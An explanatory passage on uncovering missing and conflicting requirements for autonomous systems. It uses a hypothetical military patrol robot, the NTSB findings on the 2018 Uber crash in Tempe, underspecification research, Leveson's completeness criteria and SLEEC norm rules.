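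Machine learning also makes this sort of gap harder to see. A reviewer can search a hand-written program for the code that deals with surrender and notice that there isn't any. In a learned model, the reviewer finds only a large collection of numbers, and the model returns an answer for every image, including those its developers never thought about. The usual test doesn't help much, because the test images normally use the same set of labels as the training images. If an annotator has labelled a surrendering man "armed" and the model outputs "armed", that output counts as correct.

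### Equal scores, different behaviour

Better labels and a more careful loss function would still leave some behaviour to chance. In 2020 Alexander D'Amour and colleagues described this problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They called a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that perform equally well on held-out data, the examples that developers keep out of training.

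In one experiment, researchers trained fifty copies of an image classifier that differed only in the random numbers used during training. The copies had almost the same accuracy on ordinary test photographs, but their accuracy varied much more when the researchers pixelated the photographs or altered the contrast. In another experiment, models that looked for diabetic eye disease performed similarly on photographs from familiar cameras, but less similarly on photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data. Copies of a language model also varied in how far they relied on gender stereotypes about occupations.

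Nobody had asked for these models to cope with an unfamiliar camera or to ignore stereotypes, so neither training nor the standard test favoured the copies that did. Some versions of an underspecified model will have the property that users need and others won't, and the developers cannot tell which they have until they test for it. A missing label is a different problem, because no version of the two-label classifier can report a surrender.

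These models are old, and newer ones would probably do better on blurred or pixelated pictures, but the argument doesn't depend on a model's size or age. A test score can't distinguish between two models on a property that the test doesn't measure. The Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook still lists unknown performance in untested scenarios as a difficulty with learned and other opaque components.

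One version of the patrol robot's classifier might respond mainly to the shape of a rifle, and another to how armed role-players tend to stand. Both could score 97% on images of the same role-players. If the contractor retrains the model shortly before delivery and gets the same score, testers may have examined the first version while the soldiers receive the second.

### The crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group hit and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a wide road at night, away from any crossing. The car, a Volvo SUV, was driving itself at about 44 mph with one operator in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's records to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash.

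| Seconds before impact | How the system labelled her | Where it predicted she would go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Other (an unknown object) | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, changing several times | Nowhere, or along the lane to the left |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the left |
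| 1.5 | Other | Nowhere, but already partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Along the car's own lane, directly in its way |

The system had a label for pedestrians but never applied it to the woman crossing the road. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the system predicted each object's path from its earlier positions and a goal typical of its label. For a vehicle or bicycle in a lane, that goal was usually to follow the lane. Whenever an object's label changed, the system discarded its earlier positions. It gave objects labelled "other" no goal and assumed they would stay where they were. As a result, it treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a series of new objects, each either stationary or moving along the next lane.

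According to the NTSB, the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". More exactly, the system assigned pedestrians a goal only when they were near a crossing. It might still have predicted from someone's observed speed that they would cross the road, but only if it had kept labelling them as a pedestrian.

The system detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. The car was then roughly 22 metres from the woman and would have needed about 27 metres to stop from 43 mph under the hardest braking the design allowed. The system treated this as an emergency and, as designed, suppressed braking for one second. During this second the system would check the hazard and look for another path, or the operator could take over, although the system did not alert her. Uber told investigators that it had added the delay because false alarms might make the car brake or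 swerve violently.

When the second ended, the car still could not stop in time. The system sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown, because its designers had not allowed it to brake hard only to make a collision less severe. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

Sorting these failures into the three kinds of gap takes some inference, because the NTSB says more about the system's design than about the requirements behind it. The most obvious requirement missing from the stated ones (R) is that the car must expect people to cross where they shouldn't. Signs prohibited crossing at that spot, and the pedestrian's crossing violated Arizona law. But any competent driver knows that people ignore such signs and that drivers must still try not to hit them, so this was a hidden requirement.

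Discarding the earlier positions was a failure of the specification (S). Uber presumably required the car to avoid objects it had detected. The software worked as designed and reported no faults, but the design discarded the positions that showed the object was moving across the road.

The design also relied on a domain assumption (W) that the operator would watch the road and take over in an emergency. She was streaming a television show on her phone, and looked down towards it for about a third of the time the car was moving on public roads. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause of the crash, and found that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid it or reduce the impact. It also criticised Uber, which had done little to ensure that the assumption held. Uber had removed the second operator from its test cars and rarely used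 the means it had to check on the remaining one.

The braking rule is harder to classify. R arguably lacked a requirement to reduce the harm of an unavoidable collision, but Uber's engineers had thought about emergencies and made the operator responsible for them. If she had been watching, their rule might have looked like a reasonable way to avoid false alarms.

Another failure resembles the interface faults that Lutz found. The Volvo's own emergency braking could detect pedestrians, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Both companies considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and because nobody had designed the brake module to choose between conflicting commands. After the crash, Uber moved its radars to another frequency and worked out with Volvo which command would take priority.

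Uber also changed its system to keep an object's earlier positions when the label changed, and to brake immediately in an emergency even if braking could not prevent a crash. It then replayed the crash data through the new software. The company reported that the system labelled the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and would have started braking more than 4 seconds before it. This is moderately good evidence that Uber fixed the problem it had found. But because Uber ran the simulation itself, on a case its engineers already knew about, the result is weak evidence of how the system would handle another unusual pedestrian.

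Uber's test cars had travelled that route about 50,000 times before the crash. Either nobody crossed in the same way during those trips, so they provided no evidence about the gap, or somebody did and the gap was still not fixed.

### The semantic gap

The rules about goals, earlier positions and braking look like ordinary design decisions, which engineers can make badly without any machine learning. With a learned classifier, an object's label also tends to change from one moment to the next. *Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) gives a hypothetical example in which a model assigns an object in one video frame an 83% probability of being a pedestrian. In the next frame, which looks the same to a person, the model assigns the same object a 26% probability of being human and a 67% probability of being a road sign. Uber's classifier changed its labels several times in a second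 or so, and because the system discarded earlier positions when the label changed, it failed to detect that a person was crossing the road. The rule for discarding positions would have done little harm with a classifier that seldom changed its labels.

Burton and colleagues use the term "semantic gap" for the difference between what people intend a system to do, which they often leave implicit, and the explicit specification engineers build from. They trace it to three causes: the environment is too complicated and changeable to describe in full, the system is itself complex and has incomplete information about its surroundings, and people are handing over decisions that used to involve interpretation, ethical judgement and obeying the law. All three apply to the patrol robot, because it works in a crowded street, depends on a learned classifier and does some of the watching a soldier would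 otherwise do.

Burton and colleagues argue that machine learning shifts the difficulty from specifying behaviour to checking it. Developers can supply examples of behaviour that they don't know how to put into rules, so they no longer have to derive the specification, but somebody still has to show that the learned behaviour matches what people intended. A tester can hardly show this when the intention is still unwritten.

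The term "semantic gap" is broader than the gaps in Jackson and Zave's scheme. It covers both requirements that nobody wrote down and requirements that the specification fails to satisfy, so a tester who finds a semantic gap must still work out which document to correct.

The patrol robot's label set has gaps that are fairly easy to see once one writes down what the labels leave out.

| Person in the street | Likely label | What the patrol would want to know |
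|---|---|---|
| Police officer with a pistol drawn | Armed | That he is a police officer |
| Soldier from the patrol | Armed | That she is on their side |
| Man holding a rifle above his head by the barrel | Armed | That he may be surrendering |
| Boy with a toy rifle | Armed | That the rifle may be a toy |
| Woman whose hands are behind a market stall | Unarmed | That the camera cannot see her hands |

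The labels for the police officer, the soldier and the man with the raised rifle are correct, so a developer who works only on accuracy will never improve them. The boy's label is wrong, and a better model might fix it. The woman's label may be right by luck, but the classifier cannot indicate that the evidence is insufficient.

Burton and colleagues describe ways to narrow the gap, each with a drawback. Engineers can restrict where the system operates, but that would mean keeping the robot out of crowded streets, where the patrol probably needs it most. They can confine the learned component to a small task and check its output with other sensors, which adds parts and expense. Or they can let the machine make fewer decisions, which leaves the operator more pictures to review.

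The developers could also add labels. "Police" might work if local officers wear a recognisable uniform. "Surrendering" would be harder, because annotators would disagree about it and a single photograph cannot show a sequence of actions. The developers would have to train the model on video or use other software to track what each person has done.

The natural label to add for people like the woman at the market stall is "unclear". Uber's system had a similar label, "other", for objects it could not identify. But its designers had set it to treat "other" objects as stationary, so whenever it applied that label to the woman in Tempe, it predicted that she would not move. If the patrol robot's developers add "unclear", they must also specify what the robot does after applying it, such as moving to get a better view.

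## Listing what the system should be required to do

To find requirements the developers missed, a tester needs a second list, built from other sources, to compare with theirs. If the patrol robot's developers never thought about a man surrendering, reading their documents more carefully won't reveal the omission. It helps to draft the second list before studying the developers' version. A tester who has just read "flag a person holding a weapon within two seconds" will tend to think of refinements, such as whether a knife counts, and may never ask what the robot should do about people without weapons.

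### The person who does the job now

Before a robot scouted ahead of the patrol, a soldier did the job. Human factors specialists study such jobs by task analysis, which breaks the work into steps small enough to say what the worker notices, decides and does at each one. A scout might move to the next corner, look round it, size up the people there, tell the patrol about them and keep watching until the patrol has passed. At each step, the tester asks what the scout judges, what he checks before acting on it, and what would make him refuse to go on.

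Decisions not to act are easy to overlook because they usually leave no record. *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making* (Stumborg, Roh and Rosen, 2021) retells an incident from Paul Scharre's book *Army of None*. Scharre was serving with the US Army in Afghanistan when a young girl scouted his squad's position for Taliban fighters. By this account, the law would have allowed the soldiers to fire on her, but they agreed that it would be wrong and did not. A tester who worked only from the law would not have included that judgement in the list of requirements.

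The patrol robot would label the girl "unarmed" and send nothing. If the developers then added a category for people who watch the patrol, the robot would flag her, and the operator would need a way to see that she was a child.

Scouts who are asked what they look for tend to give the answer from the training manual. In the 1980s, the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues learned more from fire commanders by going through a single difficult incident with each one several times, asking what he had noticed and what else he had considered doing. A tester could ask a scout about a time when he nearly raised the alarm.

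Memories are limited evidence. Daniels and Williams, in War on the Rocks, point out that descriptions of where a system will operate often depend on anecdotes from combat, which they consider only a useful start. A scout who has patrolled only villages may have little to say about a city. To catch mistakes, the Department of Defense recommends drawing storyboards of the system's main tasks and having operators correct them. For jobs that people have never done, such as steering a hundred drones by hand, the tester has to rely more on the other sources.

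### Keeping the purpose and dropping the procedure

In its 2025 guidebook on autonomous systems, the department also warns that stakeholders often assume, without noticing, that a machine should do a task the way people do it now, when the best way for a machine may be very different. The department wants operational need to determine the requirements. A tester who begins with the scout seems to be copying people, which the department advises against.

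The two are compatible if the tester records why the scout does each thing and bases the requirement on that reason. A good way to find the reason is to ask what would go wrong if the scout stopped doing it.

| What the scout does | What it is for | What the robot might do instead |
|---|---|---|
| Leans round a corner before stepping out | The patrol learns what is there before anyone there can see it | Drive straight round, since no one dies if the robot is hit |
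| Looks again at a man's hands | The patrol doesn't react to poor evidence | View him from another side or with a thermal camera |
| Uses hand signals | The patrol gets a warning that nobody else hears | Send a radio message |
| Mentions each person once | The soldiers can keep their attention on the street | Track the person and amend the first flag |
| Glances back at the patrol | Somebody is still receiving his signals | Exchange an automatic signal with the operator's screen |

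The procedure being copied may also exist for a reason that no longer applies. A scout who sees a dark shape in a doorway may have to assume it is a threat, because he could be shot while he decides. An unarmed robot can wait and look again. If the developers trained it to reproduce scouts' decisions, it would raise alarms about people it had time to rule out.

The scout is also useful simply because he is a person. A man who wants to surrender can shout to him, and a woman with a child can ask him whether it is safe to cross. A task analysis that lists only what the scout sets out to do omits these exchanges, so the tester also has to ask who approaches him and what they want.

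Human performance is still a useful benchmark. The department recommends comparing an autonomous system with the proficiency standards for human operators, and certifying it one task at a time, much as trainees earn their qualifications. Both methods measure results, so the system doesn't have to work the way a human does. However, the department concedes that suitable human standards may not exist. For example, it is hard to imagine a pass mark for leaving a child alone, even if scouts have one for spotting hidden rifles.

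### Law, orders, allies and bystanders

A scout knows the job but may not know all the law behind it, so the tester goes through the legal rules with a lawyer. For each duty, they ask how the person responsible for it will rely on the robot. For example, the duty to verify targets leads to a requirement for a flag that the operator can check.

Past rules of engagement and the versions that armed forces use in training show what tends to change between operations, such as the area, the definition of a hostile act or the list of groups that count as hostile. Anything that has varied before probably needs a setting that the operator can change. The tester can also read the concept of operations with a sergeant and stop at every word that needs interpreting. If it says the robot "moves ahead of the patrol", the tester can ask how far ahead the robot should be and what it should do when the patrol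 stops.

Allies may have ratified different treaties, or interpret the same treaty differently. Stumborg and colleagues list such differences, along with differing rules of engagement and cultural norms, as sources of bias when forces operate together. They also ask whether one country's forces can hand control of a system to another's. A tester could ask an allied officer what they would need to see before their soldiers acted on this robot's flag. If the officer would need a picture, a text message saying "armed person, 40 metres" would not be enough.

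The people who will meet the system in the street are the hardest to consult, because a programme usually starts years before anyone knows where the system will be used. Testers can still talk to people who have lived with foreign patrols, and to interpreters, aid workers and police trainers. Asking them concrete questions, such as how they would show the machine that they were no threat or what they would do if it blocked an ambulance, works better than asking for their values. Some people might raise their hands, others might run, and children would quite likely try to climb on it, so the requirements should cover all of these reactions.

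### The Center for Naval Analyses list

Testers can start from the list that Stumborg and colleagues compiled at the Center for Naval Analyses, the US Navy's federally funded research centre. The team reasoned that people who had written about autonomous systems would together have raised most of the legal and ethical concerns, so it collected the concerns first and then looked for categories.

The team read almost 200 documents, according to its account of the method, though the abstract refers to hundreds. Some came from campaigners who want to ban autonomous weapons and others from governments, including many Chinese and Russian documents. The team also read about self-driving cars, facial recognition and software that recommends parole, because these systems already pick people out for further action and have harmed some of them.

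Several analysts working in parallel noted 4,641 concerns. The team deleted duplicates, split entries that contained more than one idea, and removed those that did not fit its criteria. That left 565 "risk elements", each worded as a question. (A form at the front of the study gives 559.) The team then grouped similar questions into 13 "dimensions", including command and control, the system's record of its own operation, and the presence of people and objects that the law protects from force.

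Contracts usually express requirements in sentences with "shall", and the study gives an example of turning a question into such a requirement. One question asks whether the system can recognise symbols that mark protected people and objects, such as a red cross or red crescent. It becomes a requirement that the system *shall* recognise them. A tester would still need to add a distance, the lighting and an acceptable error rate.

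Stumborg and colleagues call the conversion easy, and for that question it is. But another of their questions is whether the system can engage a new target, one not on any preplanned list, without validation from a human operator. Converting it the same way would require behaviour that most readers of the questions would want to prevent. A third is whether the system can distinguish benign intentions from hostile ones, which they say would probably take extensive basic research. If that became a "shall" statement, no contractor could meet it. So before converting a question, the tester has to decide whether the system should have the ability in question and whether anyone could build a system that has it.

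The study presents the elements as things to consider, not as requirements for every system. A programme manager would discard those that do not apply and divide the rest into "threshold" requirements, which the system must meet, and "objective" ones, which are desirable if money allows. The commander who receives the system takes on any risk the programme leaves untreated.

### Uncertain identity and surrender

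The questions on protected people are more useful when read together. Several of them deal with uncertain identification, and in sequence they amount to a procedure:

1. The system calculates how confident it is in its identification of a person.
2. If the confidence is below a minimum that the commander has set, the system does not use force.
3. It gathers more data from its own sensors or from others.
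4. If the confidence is still too low, it classifies the person as "unknown" and does not engage.
5. The commander can override its decision not to act.

This lets a person with legal authority choose the threshold, but it works only if the confidence scores are reliable. The patrol robot uses no force, but similar steps could determine when it applies the label "unclear".

The questions on surrender separate cases that a developer might treat as one. The first is whether the system can detect a signal that all sides have agreed in advance. The second is whether it can recognise surrender by enemy fighters who have been trained in how to surrender to it, and the third is whether it can do so for fighters without that training. The first two cases rely on domain assumptions about the enemy, much like the electronic beacons that Sparrow considered. The third is the hardest to build and the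 closest to what the law requires, since legal protection does not depend on training. If a contractor claims that its system "recognises surrender", the tester can ask which case it means.

Other elements concern whether the system can detect when a person who has surrendered tries to escape or commits a hostile act. The patrol robot must therefore keep watching a man after it reports that he has raised his hands.

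The team chose not to rank the elements by how often they appeared, because the ability to recognise surrender came up in only two of the documents. People who write about autonomous weapons seem to take surrender for granted, and Sparrow found a similar assumption in treaties. A soldier would probably have mentioned it early in an interview, which is a good reason to interview the scout as well as read documents.

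### How far to trust the list

To validate the list, the team sent it to Department of Defense specialists who worked on the senior review of autonomous weapons, on developmental or operational testing, or on bringing new unmanned vehicles into the fleet. The team asked them about its structure and completeness and used their comments where it could, although some conflicted. A few respondents objected to elements that contradicted their own organisation's position, but the team did not remove elements for that reason because it wanted to record everybody's concerns.

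"Validated" here means that these reviewers, who knew the work well, read the list and suggested changes. Their comments are useful, but they all came from one department, and the study does not report using the list on a real system to see whether it exposed a requirement the developers had missed.

The team's criteria also leave predictable gaps. The team removed concerns that autonomy does not introduce, concerns that are neither legal nor ethical, and anything that nobody could measure, test or otherwise act on. This made sense for a study of legal and ethical risk, but it means the list will rarely help with operational requirements, such as keeping the robot out of a doorway that the patrol needs. The last criterion also resembles the department's robot arm example, in which engineers delete "untestable" behaviour. A tester should keep such entries, at least until somebody has tried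 to make them testable.

### Who should be in the room

Daniels and Williams, whose group of lawyers, philosophers and military specialists examined the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency's reconnaissance system, recommend walking through a mission in detail with process maps, which are diagrams showing each step and who or what performs it. The team looks for points where control passes between a person and the machine, where the machine selects an action, and where the screen design might sway the operator. It also records ethical risks in plain language so that people without technical training can understand them.

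Their article in War on the Rocks explains one requirement that follows from the legal rule on doubt. A system that is uncertain about someone's status has to check with an operator before acting in a way that might cause disproportionate harm. From the start, the designers have to allow time for the operator to review the case.

The same reasoning gives the patrol robot a requirement about distance. Suppose the soldiers are walking at 1.2 metres per second towards a corner that the robot has already turned. The robot takes two seconds to send a flag, the operator takes ten to study it, and warning the soldiers takes another five. When the robot first sees the person, the soldiers must be at least this far from the corner:

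1.2 × (2 + 10 + 5) ≈ 20 metres

If three other flags are waiting, the operator needs 40 seconds to get through all four, and the distance grows to about 56 metres. The robot's written requirement covers only the first two seconds.

An engineer who started from a computer vision specification might well have missed this, so the example is slight evidence for the method. But Daniels and Williams are describing their own project, and they don't say how many requirements it yielded or compare it with a project without such a team.

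For the Australian example, *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (Roberson, Bornstein and colleagues, 2022) describes the development of Athena AI, software that identifies people and objects that soldiers may not attack and alerts an operator to them. First, a former military legal officer wrote scenarios in which someone had to make a difficult decision on limited intelligence. Researchers, defence scientists and people from industry reviewed the scenarios, and the developers used them to design the screens and the first set of rules.

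The project then brought in moral philosophers, ethicists, lawyers and specialists in human factors. They considered how software could support the law and the rules of engagement, and what that might look like in code. The result was a 70-page legal and ethical framework. The team reviews it every six months, taking account of the model's performance, changes in the law and advice from weapons reviewers. Engineers and military personnel also worked through a questionnaire about data, with questions such as what would happen if the system mislabelled something. The team entered the risks in a table, with an action, a person responsible and a date for each.

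Athena AI's classifier checks for signs of surrender and injury, protected symbols and non-combatants, none of which the patrol robot's two labels cover. It is hard to give the method much credit for this, because the company had set out to build software that recognises protected people and would probably have included most of these categories anyway. Bornstein works for the company, and several of his co-authors work for the research centre that helped to design the system. Roberson and colleagues mention an independent evaluation by government scientists but do not report its results.

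IEEE 7000, a standard that the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers published in 2021, describes a more general process for any kind of system. An organisation explores how people will use the system and whom it will affect, including people who never operate it. With these stakeholders, it asks what benefits and harms might follow, how the system might affect people's character, and what duties are at stake. The participants rank the values that emerge, and the engineers turn them into requirements that they can trace back to a value. For the patrol robot, a shopkeeper's wish for respectful treatment might become a rule about how close the robot may come to a doorway. As a standard, it sets out a procedure and offers no trial of whether the procedure finds more than ordinary practice. (Other researchers interview stakeholders to collect social, legal, ethical, empathetic and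 cultural rules, or SLEEC rules, in a form that software can check.)

A convincing trial would give two teams the same system, let one of them use the process, and compare both teams' lists of requirements with the problems that appeared later. Neither the Australian article nor the American one reports such a trial. Both groups also consisted of experts, and neither article mentions consulting civilians who had lived alongside a patrol, whereas IEEE 7000 calls for consulting people like them. For a tester with a week to spare, the legal officer's scenarios are probably the best choice. They need only a few people, and a scenario about a hard decision tends to bring out judgements that a scout would forget to mention.

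### The patrol robot's list

The Department of Defense advises that a requirement should state what the system must do and leave the method to the designers, unless the method itself matters. Each requirement should set the minimum capability that the operation needs and use measurable goals where possible. The department also advises officials to specify which decisions the system will make, document the operating conditions they have assumed, and allow for changes.

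It is good advice to ask for the minimum, but someone short of money might use it to cut an update about a surrendering man as a luxury. Recording the source of each entry helps prevent this by showing which entries are based on law and which on convenience. Here is a first list for the robot.

| | The robot shall… | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | send each flag with evidence that the operator can check, such as a picture and the time it was taken | The duty to verify targets |
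| 2 | report a person as unclear when it cannot see enough, and try for a better view | The scout's second look; the legal rule on doubt; Stumborg and colleagues on uncertain identification |
| 3 | send an update when a flagged person drops a weapon, raises their hands or collapses, and keep watching | The rule protecting people who are out of the fight; Stumborg and colleagues on surrender |
| 4 | flag people early enough for the operator to review the evidence before the soldiers come into view | Daniels and Williams in War on the Rocks on time for review |
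| 5 | distinguish the patrol and its allies from possible threats | The concept of operations, as a sergeant reads it; allied practice |
| 6 | not flag the same person again unless something has changed | The scout's habit of mentioning each person once |
| 7 | let the operator change the area, the categories and the threshold in the field, and confirm each change | Rules of engagement |
| 8 | avoid injuring people or damaging their property as it moves, even when a part fails | The duty of constant care; Stumborg and colleagues on malfunctions of unarmed systems |
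| 9 | make a lost radio link obvious to the operator, then stop where it blocks nobody | The scout's glance back; Stumborg and colleagues on lost control |
| 10 | give people nearby a way to get the operator's attention | People who live with patrols |

None of the ten requirements appears in the developers' documents, which contain only the two-second rule. The ninth may be the easiest to underrate. A patrol assumes that a silent scout has seen nothing, and an operator will probably read an empty screen the same way. Without the ninth requirement, the screen would look the same whether the street was safe or the radio was broken.

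The list is still rough. "Early enough" needs a number, and the fifth entry leaves out the local police, who might work with the patrol in one town and with the enemy in the next. Only somebody in authority can decide how the robot should treat them. The tenth entry also conflicts with one purpose of the scout's hand signals, which was to keep anyone from noticing the patrol. People can ask for the operator's attention only if they notice the robot.

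## Checking the written requirements for gaps and conflicts

The tester now has ten candidate requirements for the patrol robot, and the developers have one. The tester can learn a lot by comparing the documents before anybody runs the robot. Some checks need only a spreadsheet, but for others somebody must rewrite the requirements as logic so that software can search for situations in which they fail.

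### Tracing in both directions

A trace records which item in one document leads to which item in another. To trace forward, the tester starts from each source rule, such as a treaty article or a sentence in the concept of operations, and looks for a requirement that implements it and a test of that requirement. To trace backward, the tester looks for the requirement that each test checks and the source of each requirement.

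| Source | Developers' requirement | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Concept of operations: report threats | Flag a person holding a weapon within two seconds | Two hundred staged encounters |
| Duty to verify targets | None | None |
| Protection of people who surrender | None | None |
| Duty of constant care | None | None |
| None | None | Switch off the radio and see what the robot does |

The empty cells in the middle rows are the expected gaps. The last row is a test without a requirement. The technicians may switch off the radio because they have always done this with unmanned vehicles. Somebody evidently thinks the robot should behave sensibly without a radio link, so the tester has found a hidden requirement by reading the test plan.

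Leveson (2000), in *Completeness in Formal Specification Language Design for Process-Control Systems*, calls tracing the main way engineers ensure that a subsystem's requirements cover those for the whole system. She also wants links to and from the hazard analysis, so that a reviewer can see whether a code change affects a safety constraint.

Wrong links are harder to find than empty cells. A developer might link the duty to verify targets to the two-second flag because both involve identifying threats. This fills the cell but still leaves the operator with nothing to check. For each link, the tester has to ask whether a robot could meet the requirement and still break the source rule.

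Language models did poorly at checking links between requirements when researchers gave them no examples. In *TVR* (2025), a study of car requirements, Claude 2 accepted 99.9% of the valid links but caught only 2.45% of the invalid ones. Mistral Large caught every invalid link but also rejected over 99% of the valid ones. These are old models, and the data contained few invalid links, so the exact percentages don't mean much.

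A trace also can't reveal a missing source, and a tidy trace may discourage people from looking for one. Leveson describes experiments in which people given an incomplete representation of a problem did worse than people given none. In one experiment, both experts and novices failed to consider possible faults that were missing from the diagrams they were given. This is another reason to draft the candidate list before reading the developers' documents.

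### A response to every input, and to none

Reviewers can find some gaps using only the requirements document, because it doesn't specify what the software should do in a situation that is bound to arise. *Software requirements analysis for real-time process-control systems* (Jaffe, Leveson and colleagues, 1991) sets out criteria for finding such gaps. There were originally 26, and by 2000 Leveson and her colleagues had extended them to about 60.

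The criteria treat the software as a state machine. It is always in one state, such as "searching" or "tracking a person", and each input may move it to another state and produce an output. According to Leveson, a robust specification defines a response in every state to every possible input and to receiving no input for a given time. The conditions for leaving a state must together cover every case.

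Suppose the developers write that the robot shall flag a person whose "armed" score *p* is above 0.8 and ignore a person whose score is below 0.4. The conditions are

*p* > 0.8 or *p* < 0.4

and neither is true when *p* is 0.6. A programmer will have to choose what happens, perhaps without noticing that there was a choice. The opposite mistake is to let conditions overlap. If the robot must flag people above 0.6 and ignore people below 0.7, a score of 0.65 calls for both. A summary of the criteria in the University of Washington's *Whence formulae?*, a set of course notes, therefore includes a check that the response is always determinate.

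Other criteria turn into questions about the robot fairly directly.

| Criterion | Question for the patrol robot |
|---|---|
| Response to no input | What does it do if the camera delivers no picture for three seconds? |
| Late input and old data | How old can a picture be when the robot flags somebody in it? |
| Use of all sensor data | If it has a microphone, what does it do when somebody shouts? |
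| Use of all permitted outputs | If the radio format includes an "all clear" message, when does the robot send it? |
| Start-up | If it restarts in a crowded street, does it flag everyone again? |
| Reversible behaviour | How does it withdraw a flag? |

The questions about shouting and withdrawing a flag are both relevant to surrender, although the criteria don't mention surrender or the law. The start-up question is important because, according to Leveson, most accidents happen during start-up, shutdown or changes between modes of operation.

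Engineers have used the criteria as checklists for radar systems and the Japanese module of the space station, and medical device inspectors have used them too. Leveson reports that industry found them very useful for catching important flaws but hard to apply as a checklist, and that experiments on American and Japanese spacecraft supported them. This evidence is encouraging, but she helped to create the criteria and gives no counts in this paper to measure how well they work.

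Machine learning weakens the criterion that every input must have a defined response. The robot's classifier returns a score for every image, so the requirements meet this criterion once the developers specify a response for scores between 0.4 and 0.8. The man holding his rifle overhead gets a score of 0.94, the robot flags him, and a reviewer can mark the criterion as met. The criterion covers every value the software can receive, but many different situations in the street can produce the same value.

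Leveson acknowledges that robustness in this sense doesn't guarantee that engineers have specified every assumption about the environment. She calls absolute completeness "probably unattainable" and aims for a specification complete enough to exclude systems designers and customers would not want.

She also did not accept that writing requirements in a formal language would by itself expose omissions. In 2000 she wrote that no experiment had confirmed this, and that she had seen many formal specifications with extremely important information missing. Formalizing requirements can still expose some omissions. In *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025), researchers used language models to turn aerospace requirements into logic, and one requirement failed because it said "as soon as possible" where the logic needed a time limit. The engineers who wrote it had relied on their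 colleagues to know roughly what was meant.

### SLEEC rules

Lawyers and ethicists can seldom read formal specifications, which is a problem if the missing requirements are legal or ethical. SLEEC rules, which cover social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms, are a compromise. They look like English sentences, but each has a fixed form that software can translate into logic:

```
when Trigger and condition then Response within time
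unless exception then OtherResponse
```

Triggers and responses are events, which happen at a moment and have names that start with a capital letter. Conditions and exceptions use measures, which are values the system can read, such as whether a person is awake. One rule for a home-care robot requires it to call emergency support within two minutes of the smoke alarm sounding.

In *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (2026), Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues describe a five-stage process. Engineers first list what the system can sense and do, with examples that people without technical training can follow. Ethicists, lawyers, regulators, developers and users then write the rules together. Software checks the rules against one another, the engineers build them into the system, and a further check shows whether a model of the design obeys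 them. Enforcing the rules while the system runs is a separate task. If the group can't agree, or the rules demand an ability that nobody can build, the process stops and the system may never go into use, which Calinescu and colleagues count as a good outcome.

To write a rule, the group starts with a principle, such as respect for a person's autonomy. It looks for a proxy, something observable that can stand in for the principle, and then for a capability that can detect the proxy. For the care robot, the proxy for autonomy is the user's assent, and the capability is speech recognition. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues, 2024) describes the rest as a loop in which the group drafts a rule, checks it for conflicts with what the robot can do, refines it and checks again.

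A requirement that uses "unless" can leave a gap. Troquard and colleagues follow the philosopher W. V. Quine in reading "A unless B" as "if not B, then A". On this reading, "open the curtains unless the user is undressed" does not specify what to do when the user is undressed, so a robot that opened the curtains anyway would not break the rule. To forbid this, the group has to add "in which case the robot does not open the curtains".

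The order of the exceptions matters as well. The full version of the curtain rule adds that the robot opens the curtains if the undressed user is highly distressed. If the two exceptions changed places, the robot would keep the curtains closed for a user who was both undressed and highly distressed.

Assadi and Inverardi (2026), in *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*, consider "unless" too ambiguous and replace it with a chain of "if" and "else". Their curtain rule reads: if the user is dressed, open the curtains; else, if the user is not highly distressed, do not open them; else open them. This is easier to follow, but it drops the original condition that the user has asked for the curtains to be opened. A robot that followed the rule literally would open them whenever the user was dressed. This is a small slip in an illustration, but it shows how rewording a rule can accidentally remove a requirement.

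### What the tools detect

*LEGOS-SLEEC* (Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues, 2025) presents a program that helps people write SLEEC rules, translates them into logic and checks the whole set for four main kinds of problem.

| Problem | What the program looks for | Example for the patrol robot |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict | A situation in which no behaviour obeys every rule | One rule demands a flag while another forbids it |
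| Redundancy | A rule that adds nothing to the others | A five-second limit for a flag that already has a two-second limit |
| Excessive restriction | A desired behaviour that the rules make impossible | A ban on sending pictures of people, which stops the robot from sending evidence |
| Insufficiency | An unwanted behaviour that the rules allow | The robot blocks a doorway while obeying every rule about flags |

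The care robot's rules illustrate the less obvious problems. If the robot finds somebody on the floor, it must call emergency support within four minutes, but if the person does not agree, it must not call for the next four minutes. If the smoke alarm goes off just after the person has refused help, the smoke rule requires a call within two minutes and the fall rule forbids it. Each rule is sensible, and they conflict only when a fall and a fire happen at nearly the same time. Calinescu and colleagues resolve the conflict by cutting the ban to one minute.

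The same rule is also too restrictive. An unconscious person can't assent, so the robot would not call for help within the four minutes. The measure doesn't distinguish between refusing and being unable to answer. Calinescu and colleagues repair the rule by applying the ban only to responsive users. The robot then needs a new ability, such as asking "Are you okay?" and checking for a reply.

Formal checks can catch mistakes that most readers would miss. Kwik, Zurek and van Engers, in *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, a position paper, express several legal tests for attacks as formulas. One of them comes from Article 57 of Additional Protocol I: if several military objectives offer a similar advantage, the attacker must choose the one that is likely to endanger civilians least. Their formula says, for any two targets x and y:

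if x and y offer a similar advantage and x involves less civilian harm, select x; otherwise select y

Suppose a bridge offers a much greater advantage than a radar. The condition is then false, so the formula selects the radar if x is the bridge, and the bridge if x is the radar. The article doesn't apply to this case, but the formula requires both selections. Kwik and colleagues had not built a system, and one could fix the formula by deleting "otherwise select y". A checker would find the problem if given the formula and two targets.

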